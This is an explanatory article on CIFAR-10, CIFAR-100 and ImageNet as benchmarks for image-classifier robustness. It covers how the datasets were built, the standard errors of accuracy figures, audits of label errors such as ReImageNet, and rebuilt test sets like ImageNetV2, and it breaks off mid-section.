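# CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as benchmarks for the robustness of image classifiers

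## The three datasets and how classifiers are scored on them

CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are collections of photographs, each with a label that names what the photograph shows. Researchers use them to train image classifiers, which are programs that take an image and name its subject, and to measure how often those programs are right. All three date from around 2010. They have since become the usual benchmarks for robustness, which is how well a classifier performs when the images it receives differ in some stated way from the images it learned from. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Most published claims that a classifier is robust, or that its stated confidence can be trusted, are based on tests on one of these three sets or on altered copies of them. To judge such a claim, readers need to know something about where the images and labels came from and how many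 test images were used to calculate a reported percentage.

### What a classifier outputs

Nearly every classifier tested on these sets is a neural network, a long formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The input is the list of pixel values. The output is one score for each class that the network covers. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. If there are K classes with scores z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

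p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z_K)).

A network with three classes might give a photograph the scores 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for frog. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 1.0, and dividing each by their sum, 63.0, gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The network predicts the class with the highest probability, here "cat". In their paper on *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) also describe a classifier as a function from an image to a probability distribution over the classes.

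The probabilities over the known classes always add up to one, and the network has no output for "none of these", so it still classifies a photograph of a teapot as a cat, a dog or a frog. Accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.40 counts as much as one with a probability of 0.99.

During training, an algorithm goes through labelled images repeatedly and adjusts the network's weights so that the labelled class receives more probability. It usually does this by lowering the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the training images. A large network can memorise its training images, so its accuracy on them is poor evidence of its accuracy on others. Researchers therefore hold out two other sets of images. They use the validation set to make choices, such as how long to train or which of several networks to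 keep. They are supposed to use the test set only after making those choices, since any choice that depends on test results tunes the network to those particular images.

### CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made the two CIFAR sets at the University of Toronto and named them after the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which funded the work. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each class has 6,000 images, of which 1,000 were picked at random for testing and the other 5,000 are for training. This gives 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, with no separate validation set. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

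CIFAR-100 has the same number of images and the same training/test split as CIFAR-10, but it has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. The classes are grouped into 20 superclasses of five. For example, the superclass "reptiles" contains crocodile, dinosaur, lizard, snake and turtle. Each image has a fine label for its class and a coarse label for its superclass, and the fine distinctions make the task much harder. Krizhevsky admits that some groupings are loose, such as the inclusion of mushrooms with fruit and vegetables.

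CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain different images, and their makers chose the classes so that none belongs to both. Some papers wrongly describe CIFAR-100 as the CIFAR-10 images with finer labels. CIFAR-10 has automobiles and trucks but leaves out pickup trucks, which are a class in CIFAR-100. The makers separated the classes so that images from one set could serve as counter-examples for the other, and tests for unknown classes still use them this way.

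CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were drawn from a much larger dataset, 80 Million Tiny Images. Antonio Torralba and William Freeman of MIT and Rob Fergus of New York University built it by entering some 75,000 nouns into internet search engines and shrinking the resulting images to 32×32 pixels. They labelled each image with the noun used to find it. The nouns came from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy. Nobody checked the 79 million images by hand, and in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) judged the dataset less suitable for evaluating algorithms because of its many errors.

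The Toronto group therefore paid students to sort a part of it. Each student received one class and looked through all the images that the search engines had returned for its name. A single term yielded only about 3,000 images, so the student also went through the results for narrower terms, such as "cargo ship" and "frigate" for the class "ship". Students were told to keep an image only if someone asked what it shows would be likely to answer with the class name. The image also had to look like a photograph and contain one prominent object. Unusual viewpoints and partly hidden objects were welcome. Students were to reject doubtful images, because the group considered it worse to include an image wrongly than to exclude one wrongly. The group paid by the hour so that nobody gained from rushing, and then checked every label itself. It also removed duplicates by comparing pixel values, though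 some near-copies remained.

Under these rules, the students removed images that a person would hesitate over, so the remaining images are clearer and easier to classify than a random sample from the web at the same resolution. A score of 95% on CIFAR-10 therefore measures a network's accuracy on images from which people had already removed most of the ambiguous cases.

The parent set, 80 Million Tiny Images, is no longer publicly available. In June 2020, Prabhu and Birhane (2020) showed in *Large image datasets* that its labels included racist and misogynistic slurs, which the automatic collection had copied from WordNet along with the other nouns. Nearly 2,000 images were labelled with one racial slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. Within about a week, Torralba, Freeman and Fergus took the set offline, apologised, and asked other researchers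 to stop using it and delete their copies. They did not try to clean it because, they said in a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), 80 million images were too many to inspect and 32×32 pixels were often too few for a person to recognise the content. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that a few bad images can cancel the advantage of a large dataset when its size prevents anyone from finding them.

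CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 stayed in circulation. Their class names are harmless, and people had looked at their images one by one. The withdrawal did make benchmarking harder, because no one could draw new images of the same kind from the original pool any more.

### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of images that aims to illustrate the nouns of English. Its classes are synsets, the groups of synonyms in WordNet, and by August 2014 it had 14,197,122 images across 21,841 of them. In robustness research, "ImageNet" nearly always means ImageNet-1k, a smaller dataset whose 1,000 classes the organisers of the yearly ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge fixed in 2012. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the contest, ImageNet-1k has 1,281,167 training images (732 to 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images (exactly 50 per class) and 100,000 test images (exactly 100 per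 class).

No class in the contest set is a subdivision of another, so the set includes particular breeds of dog but no "dog" class. In 2010 the organisers chose synsets at random and removed the obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they replaced 321 classes, partly because one contest task required locating the object, which made no sense for a class like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds to test fine distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. Every class has the same number of validation images, so 12% of an ImageNet score depends on distinguishing dog breeds.

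ImageNet's images came from search engines and the photo site Flickr. A search engine returns at most a few hundred to a thousand results per query, so the makers ran several queries for each category. They added words from the WordNet definition, searching for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" as well as "whippet", and translated queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, then checked the candidate images. Each worker saw a batch of images with the definition of the class and marked those that contained such an object. Several workers voted on each image, and harder classes needed more votes. An image of a cat needed few, for example, while one of a Burmese cat needed perhaps five. For every class, the makers first had at least ten people vote on a sample of images and used these votes to compute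 how likely an image was to be correct given a certain pattern of agreement. They then collected votes on each remaining image until that likelihood passed a threshold.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test images by hand and found five errors, which gives a precision of 99.7%. This figure doesn't show that each label was the only or best one, because workers only confirmed that the named object was in the picture. They weren't asked whether there were other objects or whether another of the 1,000 class names would fit better. Later audits that checked for these problems found far more doubtful labels. CIFAR labellers, by contrast, were told to exclude pictures with a second, equally prominent object.

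Prabhu and Birhane also examined ImageNet and found pictures taken without consent, including voyeuristic beach photos. ImageNet remained available. In 2021 its makers released a version with blurred faces, which changed 243,198 images, or 17% of the total. They reported that networks trained on this version lost very little accuracy.

In published work, "ImageNet accuracy" almost always means accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, because the organisers never released the labels of the 2012 test images. Contestants had to send their predictions to a server for scoring, whereas anyone can score a network on the validation images. Only the 2010 contest has public test labels, which is why Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton ran most of their experiments with AlexNet, their 2012 winner, on that older version. Using the validation images does not bias the sample, because the organisers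 collected the validation and test images together and divided them at random. But it leaves researchers with no official set for choosing between models, and unless they hold back part of the training images, they choose and report on the same 50,000 images. Users of the CIFAR sets may be tempted to do the same with the test images. Only newly collected test images can show whether years of this practice have inflated the scores.

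### Accuracy and its standard error

The basic score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test images for which the class the classifier rates most probable matches the label. Robustness papers call this clean accuracy when the images are unmodified and each has its original label, the single class name that the dataset's creators gave it.

The ImageNet contest used a more lenient measure. Each image has one label, but many images show several things. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that also contains an apple, where nothing in the picture shows which of the two the label names. They therefore let each entry offer five classes per image and counted the image as correct if its label was among them. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images counted as correct, and top-5 error is the share counted as wrong. The organisers also tried top-1 error and a graded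 measure that penalised confusing a dog with a ship more than confusing two breeds of dog. All three measures ranked the entries in the same order, so from 2012 the organisers used only top-5 error. Top-1 accuracy has since become the usual figure again. It can never exceed top-5 accuracy for the same network, so an old result and a new one are directly comparable only if both use the same measure.

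Every such percentage is an estimate from a limited number of images. Treat the test images as a random draw from some larger stock, and let p be the share of that stock that the network would classify correctly. Each image then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of p(1−p). The average over n images has a variance of p(1−p)/n, and its standard error, the typical distance between the measured and the true share, is

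SE = √(p(1−p)/n).

For a network with 90% accuracy on 10,000 images, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 10,000) = 0.003, or 0.30 percentage points. On 50,000 images it is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 50,000) = 0.0013, or 0.13 points. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value, so the true accuracy plausibly lies between 89.4% and 90.6% for the network tested on 10,000 images, and between 89.7% and 90.3% for the one tested on 50,000. Five times as many images narrow the range by a factor of only 2.2, the square root of five.

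| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Images used for testing | Test images per class | Standard error at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.30 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.30 points |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,281,167 | 50,000 (validation) | 50 | 0.13 points |

Figures for single classes are much less precise. A network that gets 80% of one ImageNet class right has classified 40 of 50 images correctly, and the standard error is 5.7 points. A ranking of ImageNet classes by difficulty for one network therefore owes a fair amount to chance.

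The uncertainty in the difference between two networks' accuracies depends on how often they fail on the same images. *ViT-5* (2026) compares a network with 86.0% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet to a previous best of 85.5% for convolutional networks, an older design. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.16 points. If the two came from separate samples, the 0.5-point difference would have a standard error of 0.22 points, and the lead would be just over two standard errors. But both networks were tested on the same images, and networks tend to fail on the same ones. The standard error of the difference is therefore roughly √m/n, where n is the number of test images and m is the number that only one of the two networks gets right. If m were 3,000, or 6% of the images, the standard error would be √3,000/50,000, or 0.11 points, and the lead would be more than four standard errors. Papers seldom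 report m, though it is easy to compute.

The formula accounts only for chance in which images were drawn for the test set. It leaves out wrong labels, differences between training runs of the same network from different random starting weights, and any gain from tuning on the test images.

### Why these sets became the default

Low storage and computing requirements are a large part of the explanation, above all for CIFAR. CIFAR-10 is a 163-megabyte download, while ImageNet takes up about 130 gigabytes. Researchers usually crop ImageNet pictures to 224×224 pixels, which is 49 times the area of a CIFAR image, and ImageNet has nearly 26 times as many training images. One pass through its training data therefore involves more than 1,200 times as many pixel values. A student with a single graphics card can train a decent CIFAR-10 network in an afternoon and try dozens of variants in a week.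 The difference matters even more in robustness work, because an attack or a set of corruptions can require running the network many times on every image.

Having a shared benchmark mattered as much. Before ImageNet, the leading yearly contest, PASCAL VOC, had 20 classes and, in 2010, fewer than 20,000 images. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) attributes the ImageNet contest's influence to every group using the same training data and the same held-out test set, so that a better score pointed to a better method. Pretrained networks extended this advantage to people who never entered the contest. TorchVision, a free software library, offers dozens of networks trained on ImageNet, and *MAPS* (2026) lists the validation accuracy of 20 of them, including AlexNet (56.52%, the lowest), ResNet-50 (76.13%) and ConvNeXt-Base (84.06%, the highest). A researcher with a new robustness test can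 run it on networks like these within days and compare the results with other researchers'.

The datasets were also hard enough to show differences between methods. The winning top-5 error in the ImageNet contest was 28.2% in 2010. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4% in 2012 (histories that give 15.3% refer to an entry trained with extra images), GoogLeNet to 6.7% in 2014, ResNet to 3.57% in 2015 and SENet to 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the contest. People sometimes called ResNet's result superhuman because a trained person's error is about 5%. That human figure comes largely from one annotator, Andrej Karpathy, who estimated his own error at 5.1% with concentrated effort; colleagues who tried less hard had error rates of 12 to 13%. On CIFAR-10, an early network of Krizhevsky's had an error rate of 18%, or 11% when he added altered copies of the training images.

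Accuracy on CIFAR-10 has little room left to improve. By 2021 a network had reached 99.5%, which leaves 50 wrong answers among 10,000 test images, with a standard error of 0.07 points. ImageNet still separates methods somewhat better. *ViT-5* calls it the most widely used benchmark for general-purpose vision networks, and reports a best result of 86.0% for a network trained on ImageNet alone. Web-scale models, trained on hundreds of millions of web images or more, score higher. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% for one such model and claims this as the record for linear probing, which keeps the trained network fixed and fits only a final layer to the 1,000 classes. Retraining all the weights can give higher figures, so the two kinds of result do not belong in one ranking. A second model in the same paper, trained without outside data, reaches 89.1%. Each figure has a standard error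 of 0.14 points, so the gap between the two models could easily be chance.

Because clean accuracy is this high, much of the interest has moved to tests that reuse the datasets but change one part of the set-up. Tests of common corruptions keep the labels but degrade the test photographs with computed noise, blur, fog or JPEG compression, in the same way for every network. An adversarial attack instead computes a small change to each photograph that makes a particular network err. The change must stay within a stated limit, called the threat model, for example that no pixel value may move by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255. Other tests use new images of the known classes, found by repeating the original collection procedure or by looking for unfamiliar views and renderings. Calibration tests leave the images unchanged and compare the network's stated probabilities with its share of correct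 answers. About 80% of the predictions made with a probability of 0.8 should be right, for example. Tests for unknown classes add images that belong to none of the classes and measure how well the network's uncertainty separates them from the rest. Hofman and colleagues, for example, mix ImageNet pictures with close-ups of textures and with nature photographs from iNaturalist.

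## Audits of the reference labels

Accuracy on CIFAR and ImageNet is measured against the original labels, so errors in those labels make the figures less reliable. A few per cent of wrong labels made little difference when networks failed on a quarter of the ImageNet images, but the best networks now disagree with the original label on only about one image in ten. Researchers who re-examined the images found that the label is wrong or incomplete in many of these cases, though their estimates of how many differ widely.

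In the fullest check so far, a group at the Czech Technical University in Prague relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel et al., 2026) describes the resulting label set, ReImageNet.

### How the Prague group relabelled ImageNet

The original crowd workers only confirmed a class name they were given. Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to draw a box around every immediately noticeable object from the 1,000 classes and name its class. None was a professional in the subject matter, though the team included dog enthusiasts and car buffs.

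Because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, the researchers sorted them into 97 groups, mostly of classes with the same parent in WordNet, and fixed by hand the groupings that made no sense. The median group has seven classes and the largest, birds, has 59. Before labelling, an annotator looked through the images of each class in a group, consulted references such as iNaturalist, and wrote a working definition in a shared table. The researchers based the definitions on the images, even where these didn't match WordNet, and preferred renaming a class to throwing out its images. For example, "ear, spike, capitulum" means a spike of grain in WordNet, but nearly all the images in that class show corn.

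OWLv2, a model that locates named objects in a picture, proposed up to five boxes per image. OpenCLIP, a model trained on captioned web images, supplied its 20 most probable classes, with example pictures of each. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions. The researchers occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

These comparisons kept turning up cases that the instructions did not cover, so the group repeatedly revised the instructions and class definitions during the work. At first the annotators were to label every visible object. But some objects were only a few dozen pixels across and recognisable only from their surroundings, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The group therefore narrowed the rule to objects that stand out. It also added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections, and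 for objects identifiable only by reading text. A second pass with the final instructions was still under way at publication, and the group expected it to bring only minor changes.

### Wrong labels, several labels and overlapping classes

Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, that 33.3% of the images have more than one valid class, and that 3.8% have none. The 12% appears to include the images with no valid class. By their counts, the original label is invalid for 2,763 images with one valid class and 1,387 with several, and another 1,886 images have no valid class. Together these make 6,036 images, or 12.1%.

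Many of these errors stem from the list of classes. An earlier paper by the same group, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024), identified 151 classes in 48 groups that overlap or nearly always appear together. "Laptop" and "notebook" are separate classes, as are "sunglasses" and "sunglass". WordNet defines a sunglass as a lens for starting fires, but the image collectors filled the class with sunglasses. "Space bar" and "computer keyboard" are both classes, although a space bar is part of a keyboard. The class "tiger cat" contains striped house cats, which also fit the class "tabby". It also contains South American wild cats and many tigers, which have their own class.

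Kisel and colleagues hired an expert to check the labels of four classes in the weasel family. The expert found that the original label was right for 68% of the validation images labeled mink, 44% of those labeled weasel, 32% of those labeled polecat and 2% (one of 50) of those labeled black-footed ferret. In that last class, 80% of the images show domestic ferrets, for which ImageNet has no class. Averaging the votes of more crowd workers does not remove systematic errors like these, because most people make the same mistake.

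### Scoring against several valid labels

With several valid labels per image, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer. Volkov and colleagues use a rule from an earlier audit, *Are we done with ImageNet?*, in which Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) counted a prediction as correct if it matched any valid label. Let L be the set of valid classes for an image, and let L* be that set plus any synonymous classes, such as "notebook" where L contains "laptop". Then

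accuracy = (number of images whose predicted class is in L*) / (number of images with at least one valid class).

Scores under this rule are not comparable with a decade of published ImageNet accuracies. The rule is more lenient, since any of four labels is correct for a picture of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. It also drops the 1,886 images without a valid class, which alone changes the score. EVA-02, a network whose last stage of training used the ImageNet labels, scores 90.73% against the original labels on all 50,000 images and 91.33% without those images.

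Volkov and colleagues also cut out 38,628 regions to return to one answer per image. Each region contains a single annotated object and as much of its surroundings as possible without touching another box. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8% on these regions. The accuracy of Gemma 4, a language model that also accepts images, fell from 75.4% to 65.8%. This test removes the leniency, but it also removes context that helps to identify an object, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule.

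### Multimodal language models and supervised networks

The new labels raise the measured accuracy of some models far more than others. On the 48,114 images with a valid class, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rises from 72.54% with the original labels to 77.64% with the new ones, while EVA-02 goes from 91.33% to 91.38%. EVA-02's lead over GPT-5.4 therefore shrinks from 18.8 points to 13.7. The largest version of SigLIP 2, a model that learned to match web images with their captions, gains 2.25 points.

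GPT-5.4's scores depend on how the researchers questioned it. They let the model describe each image freely, then used a second network to find the class name closest in meaning. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared this method with others on 625 of the classes. With the original labels, the older GPT-4o scored 70.9% when it answered freely and 76.4% when the prompt listed all 1,000 class names and any answer outside the list was mapped to the nearest name. Qwen3-VL, an open model, did better with free answers (68.7% against 66.7%). Multiple-choice questions with four options give higher scores than either method, but how much higher depends on the wrong options. The models' scores fell by 10 to 15% when classes that EVA-02 tends to confuse replaced random wrong options. GPT-5.4's 72.54% was therefore measured with only one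 of several possible methods, and part of its gap to EVA-02 may come from matching its descriptions to class names.

EVA-02 gains almost nothing because its many gains on individual images are nearly offset by losses. By Volkov and colleagues' figures, the original label is valid for 43,964 images, and EVA-02 gave a valid answer on about 42,570 of them. It matched the original label about 43,940 times, so at least 1,370 of those matches were on images whose original label is wrong. That is a third of the wrongly labelled images that have a valid class. The same calculation for GPT-5.4 does not show that any of its matches were on wrongly labelled images.

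The 625-class study includes 2,972 images that have a valid class but a wrong original label. Based on Kisel and colleagues' scores, EVA-02 repeated the wrong label on about 1,800 of these images (61%) and gave a valid answer on 28%. For GPT-4o, both shares were 38%.

The obvious explanation is that EVA-02 learned the patterns of the original labelling, because the training labels were produced in much the same way as the validation labels. For instance, ImageNet has no kayak class, and all 50 validation images in the class "canoe" show kayaks, as do many of the training images in that class. A network that learned from those images to call a kayak a canoe is correct under the original labels, while a language model that answers "kayak" is correct only if the translation step maps its answer to "canoe".

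Some of the repeated errors must have another cause. Wrong labels usually name something similar to the object in the picture, so a classifier can arrive at them by mistaking one for the other. GPT-4o's 38% gives a rough idea of how often this happens, though its training data may well have included ImageNet labels too. The new labels may also favour models trained on web images, since the annotators saw OpenCLIP's suggestions as they worked, which Volkov and colleagues list as a limitation. Given the gap between 61% and 38%, I still expect training to have a real effect, but its size will be uncertain until experts have labelled a sample without seeing model suggestions.

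Beyer and colleagues had found signs of the same habit in 2020. They compared networks with an imagined oracle that picks at random from an image's valid labels. On images labelled "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, the oracle would match the original label 29.9% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best networks of that year, matched it 71.1% of the time, and the leading networks beat the oracle across most of the 253 ambiguous classes in the test. The images evidently contain cues that help a network predict which of several valid names the original label will be. These cues need not come from a quirk of the labelling, because if the original labels tend to name the most prominent object, a network that does the same will also beat a random choice.

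As models improved over time, their gains in accuracy on the original labels carried over less to the new labels, which were based on people re-examining the images. Among the weaker half of the models tested, each extra point of accuracy on the original labels came with 0.86 points on the new ones. Among the stronger half, it came with only 0.51.

### Label errors in CIFAR and the ranking of models

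CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have no counterpart to ReImageNet. The usual estimates of their label errors come from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which searched ten datasets for wrong labels with a method called confident learning. The method requires a network's predicted probabilities for images it was not trained on. The threshold for each class j is the average probability of j over all images labelled j. An image with a different label counts as a likely j if its probability for j reaches that threshold. The method uses these counts to estimate how many labels are wrong, then flags that many images, starting with those where the probability of the most likely other class exceeds that of the given label by the most.

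Five crowd workers then looked at each flagged image and chose the given label, the network's alternative, both or neither. Northcutt and colleagues recorded an error if fewer than three workers chose only the given label.

| Dataset | Images flagged | Errors confirmed | Share of test images | Errors with an agreed replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% | 18 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% | 318 |
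| ImageNet | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% | 1,428 |

The CIFAR-10 labels are clearly the best of the three, as expected, because the ten classes are distinct and the students were told to reject doubtful images. But the 54 doubtful labels are about as many as the 50 mistakes made by a network with 99.5% accuracy, so small differences at the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking may mostly reflect agreement with bad labels. The CIFAR figures are minimums because nobody checked the images that the method did not flag.

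For ImageNet, experts reviewed one unflagged image from each class and found problems with 16% of them, which raised the estimate for the whole validation set from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of these problem images, the given label and the alternative both apply, so the original label was incomplete but not wrong. If such images are excluded, the expert figures imply that about 9% of the original labels are wrong, which is much closer to ReImageNet's 12%.

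Correcting or removing the errors barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet networks. But on the 1,428 corrected images alone, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet-Large fell from first by the original labels to 29th by the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks reproduce systematic label errors more closely. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the share of corrected images rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

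Size looks like a weaker explanation in their full results. AlexNet, an old and comparatively weak network, came last on the corrected labels. Two versions of ResNet-50 from different software libraries came second and 28th, though they have the same architecture. The selection of images may have affected the rankings, because a ResNet-50 flagged the images and generated the proposed replacement labels, which could favour networks that behave like it. The researchers saw the same reversal on CIFAR-10, but there it depends on 18 images, of which VGG-11 classified 12 correctly and the larger VGG-19 classified 7.

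### Why the audits disagree

By 2024, the labels of 57.2% of the ImageNet validation images had been checked in at least two published studies. Kisel and colleagues compared the results and found that all studies agreed on the labels of only 33% of the validation set. Volkov and colleagues later scored the same models against four of these label sets. Two of the four date from 2020. Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues produced one by having experts review the predictions of 70 models, and Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues produced the other using non-expert annotators. The third column of the table below is calculated from Volkov and colleagues' counts and includes images that an audit left without any label.

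| Audit | Images with several labels | Original label not accepted | EVA-02 accuracy | EVA-02 on the same images with ReImageNet labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beyer and colleagues, 50,000 images | 14.9% | 15.4% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues, 20,000 images | 18.3% | 4.5% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| Tsipras and colleagues, 10,000 images | 21.6% | 18.0% | 84.7% | 91.0% |
| Northcutt and colleagues, 5,440 flagged images | 11.0% | 42.1% | 76.9% | 78.7% |
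| Volkov and colleagues, 50,000 images | 33.3% | 12.1% | 91.4% | – |

EVA-02 scores about 90.7% against the original labels on each of the first three sets of images, so its accuracy ranges from 84.7% to 96.3% because of the annotators' judgements, not because of differences between the images.

The multi-label rates range from 11.0% to 33.3% partly because they measure different things. The 11.0% is a share of the 5,440 images that Northcutt and colleagues flagged as suspicious, so it is a poor estimate of the rate for ImageNet as a whole. Beyer and colleagues used six models to propose labels. When all six agreed with the original label, they kept it without asking people to review the image, so any second object went unrecorded. People reviewed only 24,889 images, and about 29% of these had several labels, which is not far from ReImageNet's rate.

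The Prague annotators looked at every image and at first labelled every object they could find. Volkov and colleagues attribute their high rate of multi-label images to this early rule. They also add broader classes automatically, so a picture of a single agaric is also labelled "mushroom" and counts as multi-label. The 33.3% rate therefore depends on these choices, and a stricter reading of "stands out at first sight" would lower it.

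Audits also differ in which errors they can find. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) started from the label set of Shankar and colleagues and had a panel of five review all 676 remaining mistakes of one large network. The panel discussed every case on which its members disagreed, and once identified a yellow car as a taxi by working out the city from a bridge in the background. It concluded that 298 of the 676 (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was acceptable, the case was unclear or the label was wrong. This raised the network's accuracy from 96.3% to 97.9%. But a review that covers only the mistakes can hardly lower a score. The panel never saw images where the network and the label were wrong in the same way, and EVA-02's record suggests that such images are common.

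The same panel judged about 41% of the remaining 378 mistakes to be major, meaning they would be obviously wrong to a person who knew the classes. Bad labels therefore don't justify treating ImageNet as solved. Vasudevan and colleagues also found 797 validation images that appear in the training set, each under a different label.

Annotators' expertise also matters. In the study by Northcutt and colleagues, crowd workers spent about five seconds on each image and experts spent 67. The Prague annotators had more time and better tools than crowd workers, but they were not wildlife specialists, and all had a European background, which could affect classes such as "abaya". When Kisel and colleagues showed annotators anonymous answers for images on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, the annotators adopted or added GPT-4o's answer in about half the cases. This is a good reason to use such models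 as a check, since a careful first pass can leave many errors, but it also shows how much the suggestions on the screen may influence the final labels. ReImageNet covers only the validation images, so it provides no error rate for the training labels.

### Errors in the test sets derived from ImageNet

Test sets made by altering the validation images, such as the corrupted copies in ImageNet-C, inherit the original labels, including any errors. Other test sets apply ImageNet's class names to new images. Volkov and colleagues estimated the label errors in several of these without relabelling them.

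The estimate of label errors in derived sets uses two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and the largest SigLIP 2, and only the images on which both predicted the same class. On ImageNet, the new labels show how often this shared prediction is wrong. On a derived set, the comparable figure is how often it differs from the given label. If the models are jointly wrong equally often on both sets, any excess on the derived set must come from label errors. On ImageNetV2, which repeated the original collection process, the models agreed on 6,801 of 10,000 images. Their shared prediction differed from the label on 11.15% of these, against 4.74% on ImageNet, and (0.1115 − 0.0474) × 6,801 gives 436 mislabelled images. This is a lower bound because it leaves out every image on which the models disagree.

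| Test set | Images | Shared answer differs from label | Shared answer wrong on ImageNet, same classes | Mislabelled images, at least | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 11.15% | 4.74% | 436 | 4.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 14.80% | 2.57% | 433 | 5.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 4.99% | 2.97% | 456 | 1.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,889 | 13.38% | 4.74% | 2,861 | 5.6% |
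| ObjectNet | 18,574 | 8.96% | 5.30% | 436 | 2.3% |

The assumption of equal joint error is most plausible for ImageNetV2, whose images most resemble the originals. It is doubtful for ImageNet-A, which consists of photographs that a network had misclassified, because two other models may well fail together on them more often than on ImageNet. Drawings pose a similar problem, since Volkov and colleagues found that every model they tested was less accurate on toys, drawings and other renditions in ImageNet. Where the models share more errors than on ImageNet, the method counts the extra errors as label errors, and the supposed lower bound can be too high.

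The comparison also mixes two kinds of label. On ImageNet, a shared answer counts as right if it matches any of several valid classes. On a derived set with one label per image, a shared answer that names a second object in the picture looks like a labelling error. Human review provides some direct evidence for ImageNetV2. Vasudevan and colleagues had the same panel review a sample of 100 of their network's apparent mistakes on that set, and the panel found that in 47 of them the prediction was correct or the label had a problem.

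## Rebuilt test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Even with perfect labels, test scores can be too high because researchers reuse the same test images. Thousands of papers report results on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images or 50,000 ImageNet images. Groups keep the variants that score well on them, and other groups build on those variants. Suppose someone tries 100 networks that all have a true accuracy of 90% and make their errors independently. On 10,000 images, each score has a standard error of 0.3 points, so the best of the 100 will score about 90.75% through luck alone. This effect is called adaptive overfitting, and the gains it produces disappear on new images.

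A group at UC Berkeley and MIT therefore repeated the original collection process to get new images. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2018) tested 30 classifiers on a new test set now called CIFAR-10.1. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) extended these tests and added a new ImageNet test set, ImageNetV2.

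### How the new sets were built

CIFAR-10 had used only some of the suitable pictures in 80 Million Tiny Images, which was still available at the time, so others were left for a new test set. Every CIFAR-10 image has an exact copy in that collection, labeled with the noun used to find it, so Recht and colleagues could work out which nouns make up each class. The most common noun in the airplane class was "stealth bomber", so a new set made up mostly of airliners would have been a different test. They used the 25 most common nouns in each class, which together cover more than 95% of CIFAR-10.

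One author then took the role of the student labellers and, after looking at the existing images for each noun, picked about 9,000 new candidates under the original instructions. A second author removed the doubtful ones, as the Toronto group had done. They drew about 2,000 images from the rest, keeping the original proportions of nouns and leaving out near-copies of anything in CIFAR-10.

For ImageNet, they imitated the validation set, nearly all of which comes from Flickr. They searched Flickr for the WordNet synonyms of each class and limited the search to the year after the original collection ended, or two years where they needed more images. They sorted the results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might depend on networks trained on ImageNet. This produced 208,145 candidate images. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 images and marked those that showed a given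 class. At least ten workers assessed each image. The grids also included original validation images to measure how often the same workers accepted them.

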